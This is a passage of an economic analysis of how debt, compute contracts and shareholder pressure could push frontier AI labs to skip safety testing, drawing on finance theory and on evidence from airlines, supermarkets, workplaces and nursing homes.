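| 30 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 35 | 80 | 55 |

Shareholders prefer to test if the lab owes less than $50 billion, and to gamble if it owes more. For any debt between the lab's value in the bad outcome and its value after a tested release, they prefer the gamble when

p × (D − L) > g

Here p is the chance of the bad outcome, D is the debt, L is what the lab is worth in the bad outcome, and g is the average loss in the lab's total value from the gamble. The left side is the loss that shareholders pass on to lenders. With $80 billion of debt, it is 0.5 × (80 − 30) = $25 billion, well above g, which is $10 billion.

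Few releases are as risky as a coin toss. Suppose instead that skipping the tests would make the lab worth $104 billion, but with a 5% chance of wiping it out. The lab would then be worth $98.8 billion on average, so g is $1.2 billion, and shareholders prefer to skip the tests once the debt exceeds $24 billion. If the lab owed only $400 million, or 0.4% of its value, shareholders could shift only $20 million of that average loss to lenders. OpenAI's bank credit line is a similarly small share of its valuation, so it gives shareholders almost no reason to take such a risk.

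A slump could change this without any new borrowing. If every value in the first example halved, shareholders would prefer the gamble whenever the debt exceeded $25 billion.

Contracts to buy computing power can have the same effect as debt. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, not far below the $965 billion valuation from its last funding round. Counting all of that as debt would overstate the problem, because Anthropic gets computing power in return. But if a lab had promised $60 billion for capacity that would sell for only $20 billion in a slump, the other $40 billion would then work like debt. If the lab failed, its suppliers would bear much of that loss.

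### Why lenders rarely let it get that far

Lenders can anticipate this temptation. If they expect the lab in the first example to skip its tests, they will lend only $55 billion in return for a promise to repay $80 billion, ignoring interest. The owners then have $55 billion in cash and shares worth $35 billion, or $90 billion in total. If they could convince lenders that the lab would test, they would have $80 billion in cash and shares worth $20 billion, or $100 billion in total. The owners therefore bear the $10 billion loss from the expected gamble when they borrow.

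This gives the owners a reason to limit their own choices. If independent testers with the power to block a release cost the lab $3 billion, the owners would still be $7 billion better off than if lenders expected a gamble. Jensen and Meckling call this kind of spending a bonding cost, and give the example of a company that pays an outside auditor to reassure its lenders.

The danger is greater if the lab's choices change after it borrows. A covenant can rule out some gambles, but Jensen and Meckling thought that complete protection would need rules so detailed that lenders would almost have to run the company. A loan signed in 2026 could hardly list the tests that a model trained in 2029 will need.

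Jensen and Meckling also discuss an objection from the economists Fama and Miller, who thought conflicts between shareholders and lenders were probably unimportant in practice because a good investment usually makes both the shares more valuable and the debt safer. Jensen and Meckling replied that only evidence could settle how often those two outcomes conflict. For a lab with little debt, Fama and Miller are probably right, since a release that destroyed the lab would cost its shareholders far more than its lenders.

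### Safety work that mostly helps lenders

Shareholders may also refuse to pay for safety work if lenders would get most of the benefit. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, showed that if debt falls due after an investment, shareholders will put in the money only if

value created > cost of the investment + debt owed

This is for a company with no other assets. Without debt, they would invest whenever the value exceeded the cost.

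Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has a 20% chance of an incident that would cut its value to $30 billion. It could halve that chance by spending $5 billion on safety work, which its shareholders would have to fund. The work is worth $7 billion on average, since it removes a 10% chance of losing $70 billion. If the lab owes $20 billion, all of that benefit goes to shareholders. If it owes $80 billion, shareholders gain only $2 billion, because they had only $20 billion to lose, and lenders gain the other $5 billion. The shareholders would then refuse to fund the work, because it would cost them more than they would gain.

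Myers counted maintenance, staff training and research as investment. Much of a lab's safety work would also count, and it is easy to postpone.

The lenders could solve the problem by sharing the cost. If they paid $4 billion and the shareholders $1 billion, each side would gain $1 billion. Such a deal is easier to arrange with a few banks than with thousands of bondholders. It is possible only if the lenders understand the risk well enough to know the work is worth paying for.

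Writing the spending into the original loan is harder. As Myers points out, limited liability means lenders cannot force shareholders to put in more money, and managers who dislike an investment can always say it is not worth the cost. A lab could instead set the money aside in an account reserved for safety, but it would then have to spend it even if the work turned out to be useless, unless the contract let someone release the money for other uses.

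Short-term loans avoid part of the problem. If the debt falls due before the lab decides on the safety work, either the shareholders repay it and keep the whole benefit of the work, or the lenders take over the company and can do the work themselves. But a lab with short-term loans must refinance more often, which exposes it to the kind of pressure He and Xiong describe. The conflict between shareholders and lenders is strongest in financial distress, when shareholders may prefer low investment, according to Becker and Strömberg.

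Customers can suffer as well. Maksimovic and Titman (1991) showed in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* that debt can make it harder for a company to convince customers that its products are good. For example, a lab might save $1 billion this year by testing less, but lose $3 billion of future profit when customers found out. A lab without debt would do the tests. But if lenders would take $2.5 billion of that future profit, testing less would cost shareholders only $500 million later, and they might prefer to have the $1 billion now.

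Maksimovic and Titman found that debt can have the opposite effect at companies whose assets would sell well in a liquidation. This finding applies better to a company that owns its data centres than to a lab that leases them, because much of the lab's value lies in its staff, models and reputation.

Business customers also care whether a supplier survives. Jensen and Meckling used the example of computer makers, whose buyers relied on them for repairs and new software. A company that has built its products on one lab's models is in a similar position. If customers started to leave because they doubted an indebted lab would survive, the lab would need the revenue from its next release even more.

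### Harm that a lab could not pay for

So far the lab and its lenders have borne all the losses. A dangerous model could also hurt people who have no dealings with the lab. They could sue, but the lab could not pay them more than it has.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how much care people take when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of harm as if it cost only $30,000. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even if the plant shouldn't be built, and then spend too little on making it safe.

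Debt makes this worse because it reduces what shareholders have to lose from the company's value, V, to V − D, where D is its debt. Suppose a lab is worth $50 billion, an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and a test that costs $150 million would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%.

| | Average loss avoided | Worth $150 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The public | $1 billion | Yes |
| Shareholders, no debt | $500 million | Yes |
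| Shareholders, $40 billion of debt | $100 million | No |

Secured lenders may not insist on the test either, since they could recover most of what they are owed from their collateral even if accident victims got little.

The example assumes strict liability, under which the lab pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, which gives it a stronger reason to test. If the indebted lab skips the test, its shareholders face a 2% chance of losing $10 billion, or $200 million on average. If it runs the test and the court accepts that as sufficient care, they lose only the $150 million the test costs. This stronger incentive depends on the court knowing how much care is sufficient, which is difficult to judge for a new kind of model.

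A lender could require the lab to buy liability insurance. Otherwise the lab may buy too little, since part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay even if uninsured. Shavell found that insurance leads to proper care if the insurer can check the precautions and set the premium accordingly. If it cannot, the insured company may become less careful.

Debt makes little difference to shareholders' incentive to avoid the largest risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a lab worth $1 trillion could cause $10 trillion of harm, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss even if the lab had no debt. Adding $5 billion of debt would reduce their maximum loss from $1 trillion to $995 billion.

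### How long a lab can wait

By November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, according to Parekh's summary of a report by Axios. The debate included whether to keep future models for internal use only. A lab that keeps a model back loses the revenue it would have earned, but most of its bills stay the same. The number of months it can wait is

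cash ÷ (fixed obligations + other costs − revenue)

with the last three measured per month. If revenue covers the costs, the lab can wait indefinitely.

Suppose a lab has $12 billion in cash and revenue of $3 billion a month. Each month it owes $3 billion in fixed obligations and spends another $1 billion on staff and everything else, so it loses $1 billion a month and its cash lasts a year. If it withholds its next model and customers move to a competitor, revenue falls to $2 billion a month and the cash lasts six months.

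| Case | Fixed obligations | Other costs | Revenue | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 12 |
| Withholds it | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 6 |
| Withholds it and halves other costs | $3.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion | 8 |
| Withholds it, with half the fixed obligations | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 24 |

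A lab would run out of cash on the same day whether the $3 billion it owed was interest, rent for chips or a payment for cloud computing. A lab with no loans can therefore be under as much time pressure as one with large debts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points to the same mismatch at Anthropic, which owes its suppliers billions while its customers can leave at any time.

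Labs can cancel some computing contracts early. According to inter.capital, Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about $3.75 billion at any one time. If $1.25 billion of the monthly obligations in the example came from such a contract, and the lab gave notice on the day it withheld the model, its cash would last 11 months instead of six. This assumes it could keep serving its remaining customers with less capacity.

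Loans affect how long a lab can wait mainly through their due dates. Suppose the lab that withholds its model raises another $5 billion. If it sells shares, it can wait eight and a half months. If it borrows the money at 6%, interest costs only $25 million a month and shortens the wait by about three days. But if the loan falls due after six months, the lab will have only $4.85 billion left to repay $5 billion. It will default unless it can refinance, so the loan gives it almost no extra time.

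A covenant can bring the deadline closer still. If the lab must hold at least $4 billion in cash, it can spend only $8 billion of its $12 billion before it breaks the covenant, and that money lasts four months. If selling shares takes three months, the lab has to start the sale after one month, so it has only that month to decide whether the model is safe enough.

Under the formula, a lab with large obligations faces serious pressure to rush only when the time it needs for safety work approaches the time it can afford to wait. A lab that could wait five years has no financial need to skip two months of testing, even if each month costs it $1 billion.

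### Why lenders might make a lab more careful

In the first example, an untested release cost the lenders $25 billion on average, so they would have voted for the tests if they could.

Lenders would sometimes want a lab to be too careful. Suppose the lab could start a research project that would leave it worth either $200 billion or $40 billion, with equal chances. The average of $120 billion is more than the $100 billion it would be worth without the project. But lenders who are owed $80 billion would receive only $60 billion on average, so they would prefer the lab not to try. Jensen and Meckling noted that lenders with enough power could force a company to take too little risk, but set the problem aside by assuming that lenders' rights were strictly limited.

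Lenders' caution protects the public only from harms that would also stop the lab from repaying, and only until the loan ends. A bank whose loan falls due in June may welcome a release that brings in cash by May, even if the model could cause an expensive accident the following year. Lenders holding twenty-year bonds have more reason to worry about that accident.

Debt may also stop managers from wasting money. Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) observes that managers often want their companies to grow even when growth is unprofitable. Oil companies had a lot of spare cash after oil prices rose in the 1970s. They spent heavily on exploration that earned too little and bought businesses they did not understand. Exxon, for example, bought an office equipment maker. Debt can prevent this because managers have to pay the cash to lenders or risk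 bankruptcy.

If the same applied to a lab, debt might stop it from buying chips it could not use profitably, and so slow its development of more capable models. But Jensen expected the effect to matter less at fast-growing companies that have many profitable investments and no spare cash, because they must keep asking investors for money anyway. In Jensen's main example, the company also hands the borrowed money to shareholders, so managers have less to spend. Labs instead borrow to build more, which gives their managers more to spend until the debt falls due.

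Even where Jensen's view of debt as discipline applies, lenders might count long-term safety research as waste. *Capital structure puzzle*, a later critique of research on corporate borrowing, argues that economists should largely ignore Jensen's view.

Lenders can slow a lab down more reliably by refusing to lend. In October 2026, *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among the lenders funding the AI boom. A day later, *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) reported that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit. With less credit, labs would get fewer new data centres and might train their next models later. But a lab that had already signed contracts would still have to pay, so it might release its existing models sooner.

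Some kinds of financing reduce the conflict between lenders and shareholders. Jensen describes "strip financing", in which each investor holds the same percentage of a company's debt as of its shares. In the first example, an investor with 10% of each would get $10 billion from a tested release and $9 billion on average from an untested one, and so would prefer the tests.

Convertible notes can work similarly. Suppose the lenders could exchange their $80 billion claim for 80% of the company. After a tested release, they would get $80 billion whether or not they converted, and the original shareholders would keep $20 billion. If an untested release succeeded, the lenders would convert and take $120 billion of the $150 billion. The shareholders would get either $30 billion or nothing from an untested release, an average of $15 billion. That is less than the $20 billion from a tested release,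 so they would no longer want to gamble. Amazon and Broadcom both have convertible agreements with Anthropic, though the effect depends on the conversion prices.

### Pressure from shareholders

Selling shares creates no debt, but shareholders who paid a high price expect fast growth. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* reports that Anthropic might seek a valuation of $2 trillion in its IPO, about 31 times its annualized revenue in July. At that ratio, each extra $1 billion of annualized revenue would add $31 billion to the company's value. A lender that already expected the lab to repay would gain nothing from the extra revenue.

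Morningstar also advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its most capable models. Investors who follow this advice might pay less for a more careful lab, or more if they think its safeguards would prevent expensive accidents or attract cautious customers.

Even fast growth can disappoint shareholders. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the news reduced the company's expected value by about 4%. On a valuation of $965 billion, that is almost $39 billion, more than twice its planned bank credit line.

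A lower valuation matters most when a lab is about to sell shares. Suppose a two-month delay costs a lab $2 billion in lost profit, however it is financed. If the lab is also about to sell $60 billion of shares and the delay lowers the price by 4%, existing shareholders lose roughly another $2.4 billion, even if the price soon recovers. Suppose instead that the lab is deep in debt and short of cash, and the delay raises its chance of default by ten percentage points. If default would cost shareholders $50 billion, the delay costs them an average of $5 billion on top of the lost profit.

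Shareholders put pressure on even healthy labs, while debt creates almost no pressure until repayment is in doubt, when the pressure can grow very quickly. A lab whose founders control the votes can disappoint its shareholders for years, but it cannot delay a loan repayment without the lender's consent. The two kinds of pressure can also combine, as when a lab that plans to repay a bridge loan by selling shares needs good sales figures before the loan is due.

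Equity can create the same incentive to gamble as debt. A stock option that lets an employee buy a share for $80 is worth $20 if the share price is $100. If an untested release would make the price equally likely to rise to $150 or fall to $30, the option would be worth $70 or nothing, an average of $35. The shareholders in the first example face the same payoffs, so staff with many such options could prefer the release even at a lab with no debt. Employees who own ordinary shares would lose money on average from the same gamble.

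The examples all assume that managers act in the shareholders' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors could therefore reject a gamble that would make shareholders richer. But the company would still owe the same rent, and a board that wanted to withhold a model would need enough cash to pay it.

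Competition adds to the pressure however a lab is funded. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders said the race for AI supremacy might be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the lab will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not otherwise slow down on its own.

If all the labs slowed down together, each would lose fewer customers to its competitors. If the lab in the earlier example lost $300 million of monthly revenue instead of $1 billion, its cash would last about nine months instead of six. Investors might still object to slower growth across the industry. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that it was unclear how the two companies' promises to slow the pace of AI development would affect their planned share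 sales. The labs' computing suppliers would still expect payment on the original schedule unless they agreed to change it.

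## Evidence from other industries on debt, quality and safety

Frontier labs have not borrowed for long enough, or had enough serious accidents, for anyone to measure how debt affects the safety of their models. Economists have measured debt's effects on quality and safety at airlines, supermarkets, factories and nursing homes. Both usually got worse at companies that were deep in debt or short of cash, although some companies improved after buyouts that added a lot of debt.

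The effect of debt on quality and safety is hard to isolate, because a badly run company may both borrow too much and neglect its equipment. The better studies compare the same company at different times, or look at events that changed a company's finances but were unrelated to how it was run.

### Accidents and lost bags at airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. They had roughly 980 accidents in that time, about 120 of them fatal. In Rose's model, the expected number of accidents at an airline in a given year is

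departures × e^(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. The other factors include the year, flight length and the airline's experience. If b is negative, more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident also costs money, so low profits in the same year could be a result of the accident instead of its cause.

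Rose estimated b at about −0.97, which means that an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the link became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so it is unlikely to exist only because some airlines had managers who were bad at both profits and safety.

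At the six largest airlines, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that regulators may have watched these airlines more closely, or that the airlines could raise money more easily.

The study is also mostly about profit rather than debt. Rose did compare airlines' interest coverage (earnings divided by interest payments) with reports of near misses and other hazards from 1981 to 1986. Higher coverage was associated with fewer reports at medium and large airlines but more at small ones, which is hard to explain. Airlines that care about safety may also report more of their own mistakes.

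A 1997 airline study by Dionne and colleagues, cited in Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), found some evidence that debt itself affected accidents, but only at airlines with negative equity. These airlines owed more than the book value of their assets, so their shareholders had little left to lose.

Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. They also cut fares, which brings in cash quickly. Service improved after an airline filed for bankruptcy. One likely reason is that filing stops most debt payments, so the airline can afford to spend more on service.

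Lost bags and late flights are common enough to measure well. However, an airline can save money on baggage handling without cutting aircraft maintenance, so the study is weaker evidence about safety. Financial distress can also come from a recession or high fuel prices, which affect service whether or not an airline has borrowed much. Phillips and Sertsios tried to correct for this.

### Empty supermarket shelves

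*Running on Empty* (Matsa, 2011) found that supermarket chains that took on high leverage ran out of goods more often. It matched the chains' debts with records from US government surveyors, who visit shops every month to collect prices for the consumer price index and note when an item is missing.

The number of missing items rose by 8% to 9%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* (2011). If 50 of every 1,000 items had been missing before, about 54 would be missing afterwards. A shopper might not notice the difference on one visit, but some regular customers would eventually go elsewhere.

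Safeway borrowed heavily in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. Matsa estimates that the cut saved $19 million a year but reduced long-run profits by about $68 million. If the $68 million is a total and not a yearly loss, the savings would have covered it in less than four years, which makes the example weaker evidence against heavy borrowing.

Supermarkets that take on this much debt often change owners and managers at the same time, and the new ones may prefer to keep more or less stock. This makes it harder to attribute differences in stock to the debt alone.

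Competition had a larger effect on stock shortages than debt did. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, found that shortages at large competing chains fell by about a third when Walmart arrived. Shoppers can see an empty shelf and change shops, so even an indebted supermarket has a reason to keep its shelves full.

Debt seems to matter less for quality when a company has enough cash. Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013) estimated the quality of 6,229 French companies' exports. Companies with more debt relative to their assets exported lower-quality goods, but only if they did not generate enough cash themselves to cover their current expenses.

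### Workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw provide the most detailed evidence on debt and safety. They matched US government injury records for 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. A 5.6% increase would raise the average rate of 4.13 injuries per 100 employees to about 4.36.

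That is a modest effect, but it is larger than earlier estimates of how a workplace inspection ending in a penalty affects injury rates. The estimate compares different years at the same workplace and allows for trends in each industry and state. Debt also predicted injuries in the next two years, but injuries did not predict later debt, as they would have if accidents had forced companies to borrow.

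Cohn and Wardlaw do not regard this as strong proof that debt caused the injuries, because something else could have changed at the same workplaces. So they also studied three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows the estimated effect of a change in yearly cash flow of about 15% of a company's assets, which is large but not rare.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
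|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary tax cut on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer | The size of the windfall is an estimate |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more | The two groups already differed before the crisis |
| Changes in oil prices, 2002–09 | Oil companies' other businesses | 8.4% fewer when oil rose | Only 150 workplaces at 19 companies |

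Each event has a weakness, but all three are unlikely to mislead in the same direction. In the tax and oil cases, more indebted companies also responded more strongly to extra cash. The credit crisis is the closest to what a lab might face, because the companies in it suffered from when their debts fell due, regardless of how their business was doing.

Companies that let injuries rise probably also harmed themselves. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000, including lost working time and the higher wages people want for dangerous jobs. They warn that this figure depends on many assumptions.

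An older study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found the opposite, that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. It had a small sample and did not follow the same companies over time. It also measured safety by counting violations, which misses ways of saving money that hurt people without breaking a rule, such as training new staff for two days instead of four.

Lenders can also exert pressure directly. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that breaches of loan covenants led to more injuries.

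### Product recalls

*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) addresses more directly whether debt leads companies to sell unsafe products. It found that companies with higher leverage, or a higher risk of distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

Part of their evidence comes from two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, so no single badly run company could have caused them. They also found that companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began had worse recall records.

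Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they require both a defect and a decision to admit it. A company that is short of money might put off a recall it cannot afford. In that case, the products of indebted companies would be even less safe than the recall figures suggest. Regulators may also look harder at companies in financial trouble, which would raise those companies' recall figures and make their products seem less safe than they are.

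### What happened after debt-financed buyouts

In a typical buyout, a private equity firm buys a company partly with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay. The company's debt rises sharply, but it also gets new owners and often new managers with different pay. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) describes the dispute over the effects of buyouts. Critics blame buyouts for heavy debt and short-term cost cutting, while supporters say that debt disciplines managers and also point to active owners and strong incentives. Because these changes happen together, buyouts are weaker evidence about the effects of debt than the injury study.

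#### Restaurants

In *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (2016), Bernstein and Sheen used health inspections to see how restaurants changed after private equity firms bought their chains. In a 2013 draft, they counted 101 buyouts between 2002 and 2012 and used inspections of more than 50,000 restaurants in Florida. Restaurants became cleaner, safer and better maintained after the buyouts, and the improvement was especially clear for the most dangerous violations.

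Many chains own some restaurants and license others to franchisees, who run them under the same name. A private equity firm that buys a chain has limited control over the franchised restaurants. The restaurants owned by the chain improved more than the franchised ones, which is good evidence that the new owners caused the extra improvement. If the brand had been improving anyway, both groups should have improved equally.

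In a 2014 draft, Bernstein and Sheen found that the restaurant chains made these gains while slightly reducing staff and lowering menu prices. The gains were clearest where the private equity firm had experience in the industry, so knowing how to run a restaurant may have mattered more than the debt.

#### Nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of US nursing homes increased patients' mortality by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined, which helps explain the increase.

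After a buyout, nursing homes took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have understated the harm. The study corrected for this by using how far patients lived from different nursing homes. Distance affects which nursing home a patient chooses, but it should have little to do with how ill the patient is.

The 11% increase applies to patients whose choice of home could have gone either way. It may not hold for patients who would have entered the same home anyway, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the harm fell on a subset of patients. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10%, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

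The profit motive alone cannot explain the result. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) reports that the researchers compared nursing homes owned by private equity with other for-profit homes and separated the effect of private equity from that of joining a chain.

Debt and rent are more plausible causes. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group that quotes an earlier version of the study, reports that after a buyout interest payments rose by about 325% and lease payments by 75%, while cash on hand fell by 38%. Suppose a home with annual revenue of $10 million had been paying $100,000 a year in interest and $400,000 in rent. After the buyout it would pay $425,000 and $700,000, or $625,000 more in total. Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* puts profit margins in the industry at 1% to 2%, so the home would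 have earned at most $200,000 a year before the buyout. It would have to find most of the extra money by charging more or cutting costs, and nurses are among its largest costs.

#### Why the results differ

A restaurant customer who finds a dirty table can eat elsewhere the next day, but frail nursing-home patients may be unable to judge their care or move out, and the government often pays their bills. Constantine Yannelis, one of the nursing-home researchers, told Quartz that homes have little incentive to deliver better care.

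Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because diners rarely see the kitchen, where many of the dangerous violations happen. Food poisoning at one restaurant can also frighten customers away from a whole chain, and keeping a kitchen clean costs much less than employing enough nurses. Even a heavily indebted owner has good reason to be careful when safety is cheap and mistakes are expensive for the owner.

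Other buyouts had good results too. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that workplace injuries fell after private equity firms bought companies, even though Cohn and Wardlaw's other study linked debt to more injuries. The three researchers argue that companies face less pressure to meet short-term targets once they leave the stock market. If they are right, the reduced pressure from shareholders did more to lower injuries than the new debt did to raise them.

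Buyouts can also speed up product launches. *Barbarians at the Store* (Fracassi, Previtero and Sheen, 2019) found that makers of consumer goods increased their sales by 50% after a buyout, compared with similar companies. The growth came from new products and expansion into new areas, while prices of existing products rose by only about 1%. The new owners seem to have provided money and expertise the companies had lacked, so the study does not show that the need to repay debt made anyone launch sooner. Sales figures are also weak evidence of whether the new products were safe.

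### Pressure from profit targets

Some companies take risks because they are close to a target, regardless of how much they owe. Peter Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

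This complicates Rose's finding that higher profits mean fewer accidents. An airline that is slightly short of its goal can reach it by postponing some maintenance. Postponing maintenance wouldn't help an airline that has missed its goal badly, and is unnecessary for one that has easily beaten it.

Stock-market expectations seem to work the same way. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that injuries were more common at companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them completely or beat them comfortably. These companies may have cut safety spending to reach the forecast, though a rushed quarter could have raised both injuries and profit.

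In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. US investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, which they attributed to pressure to cut costs. BP could easily have afforded a new valve, as it was one of the most profitable companies in the world at the time.

A lab just short of a covenant's limit or one of Google's revenue targets would be in a similar position to an airline just short of its profit goal.

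### What carries over to AI labs

Most labs owe much less than the companies in these studies. If Anthropic drew the whole $15 billion bank line reported in September, its debt would be at most about 10% of its assets, even if those assets were only the borrowed money and the cash it held in June. If the effect on safety were proportional to Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate for injuries, the effect would be about 2.6%.

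Leases could make a much bigger difference. If Anthropic's $321.4 billion of future leases all began at once and counted as debt, they would equal about 70% of its assets on the same rough basis, and the effect would be about 18%. This overstates the problem, since the leases begin over several years. It is also not known whether debt affects unsafe releases in the same way as it affects factory injuries.

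The effect should be smaller at companies with plenty of cash. The French exporters' debt mattered only when they were short of money, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines. Labs that can easily sell shares are in a similar position. Labs also have a reason to maintain quality because business customers can switch to another lab if a model is unreliable, as shoppers can switch stores when the shelves are empty. Both protections weaken in a slump, when a lab may lose customers and investors at the same time.

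The effect could be larger at AI labs, because they face weaker inspection and have more freedom to decide how much testing is enough. Regulators checked the airlines, restaurants, workplaces and nursing homes in these studies, and safety still varied with the owner or the company's finances. Customers can judge whether a model writes good code, but they would struggle to tell whether it had become slightly more likely to help someone build a weapon.

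Factory workers can ask for higher wages to do dangerous jobs, and airline passengers can switch airlines. But someone hurt by a cyberattack that used a lab's model may never have been the lab's customer, so the lab loses less business from harming them than a supermarket loses from disappointing its shoppers.

A lab also has more to gain from cutting safety work. Supermarkets and factories saved what they would have spent on stock or training. A lab that skips a test can release its model sooner, which may be worth far more than the test costs. Anthropic had revenue of about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model added 10% to that, each month of delay would cost about $560 million in revenue. None of these studies measures whether debt makes a company launch a product too early, which may be the most important effect of debt at a lab.

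Debt could have a larger effect than any in these studies on a lab that could run out of money before it finished its tests, but nobody could confirm this by counting accidents. If each major release from a cautious lab had a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and each one from an indebted lab had a 1.1% chance, a researcher would need data on more than 150,000 releases from each kind of lab to detect the difference reliably.

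Outages and ordinary software faults happen often enough to measure, so the studies of lost bags and empty shelves are a better guide to them than to disasters. But a lab could let its customer service decline and still test its models properly.

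## How labs with more and less debt have behaved

In 2025, xAI and X owed more than five times their yearly revenue, so xAI should have hurried most if debt makes labs hurry. It released a major model without a safety report nine days after borrowing $5 billion, but OpenAI and Google, which had very little debt, had done much the same that spring.

### The five companies' finances

The figures below are for the end of September 2026, or the quarter that ended then, unless the table gives another date. "Press" marks figures from news reports. The cash figures for Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta include securities they could sell quickly.

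| Company | Debt | Purchase commitments and leases | Cash | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | $38.0 billion | Unconfirmed | $51.3 billion | $14.6 billion | $2.8 billion profit |
| OpenAI | $5.2 billion bank line, undrawn in August (press) | Over $665 billion in July (press) | Unconfirmed | $50 billion annualized (press) | Loss (press) |
| Anthropic | None in June (press) | $900.9 billion | $131.7 billion in June | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
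| Alphabet (Google) | About $47 billion in December 2025 | $1.08 trillion | About $127 billion in December 2025 | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion profit |
| Meta, December 2025 | $58.7 billion | Unconfirmed | $81.6 billion | $59.9 billion | $24.7 billion profit |

SpaceX and Meta look the most exposed by debt, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which have almost no debt of their own, look the most exposed by spending commitments relative to revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover what it has promised to pay, and press figures for OpenAI also imply about 13 years. Alphabet's commitments, which *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) takes from the company's quarterly report, equal about two years of revenue.

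SpaceX is much stronger financially than xAI was on its own. Its AI division's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, as Gerut reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). SpaceX also spent $19.6 billion on equipment and buildings that quarter, and analysts expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. The cash shown in the table, from SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), would cover less than eight months of spending at that rate.

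Even Alphabet no longer pays for its data centres entirely out of income. It made the operating profit shown in the table, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but its capital spending of $51.4 billion was 121% of the cash its operations generated. It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the quarter, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026).

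Anthropic's reported losses make its finances look worse than they are. Rijo reports that its third-quarter costs included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 came mostly from its convertible notes, whose recorded cost rose with the value of its shares. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of cash, so it had used very little of its investors' money.

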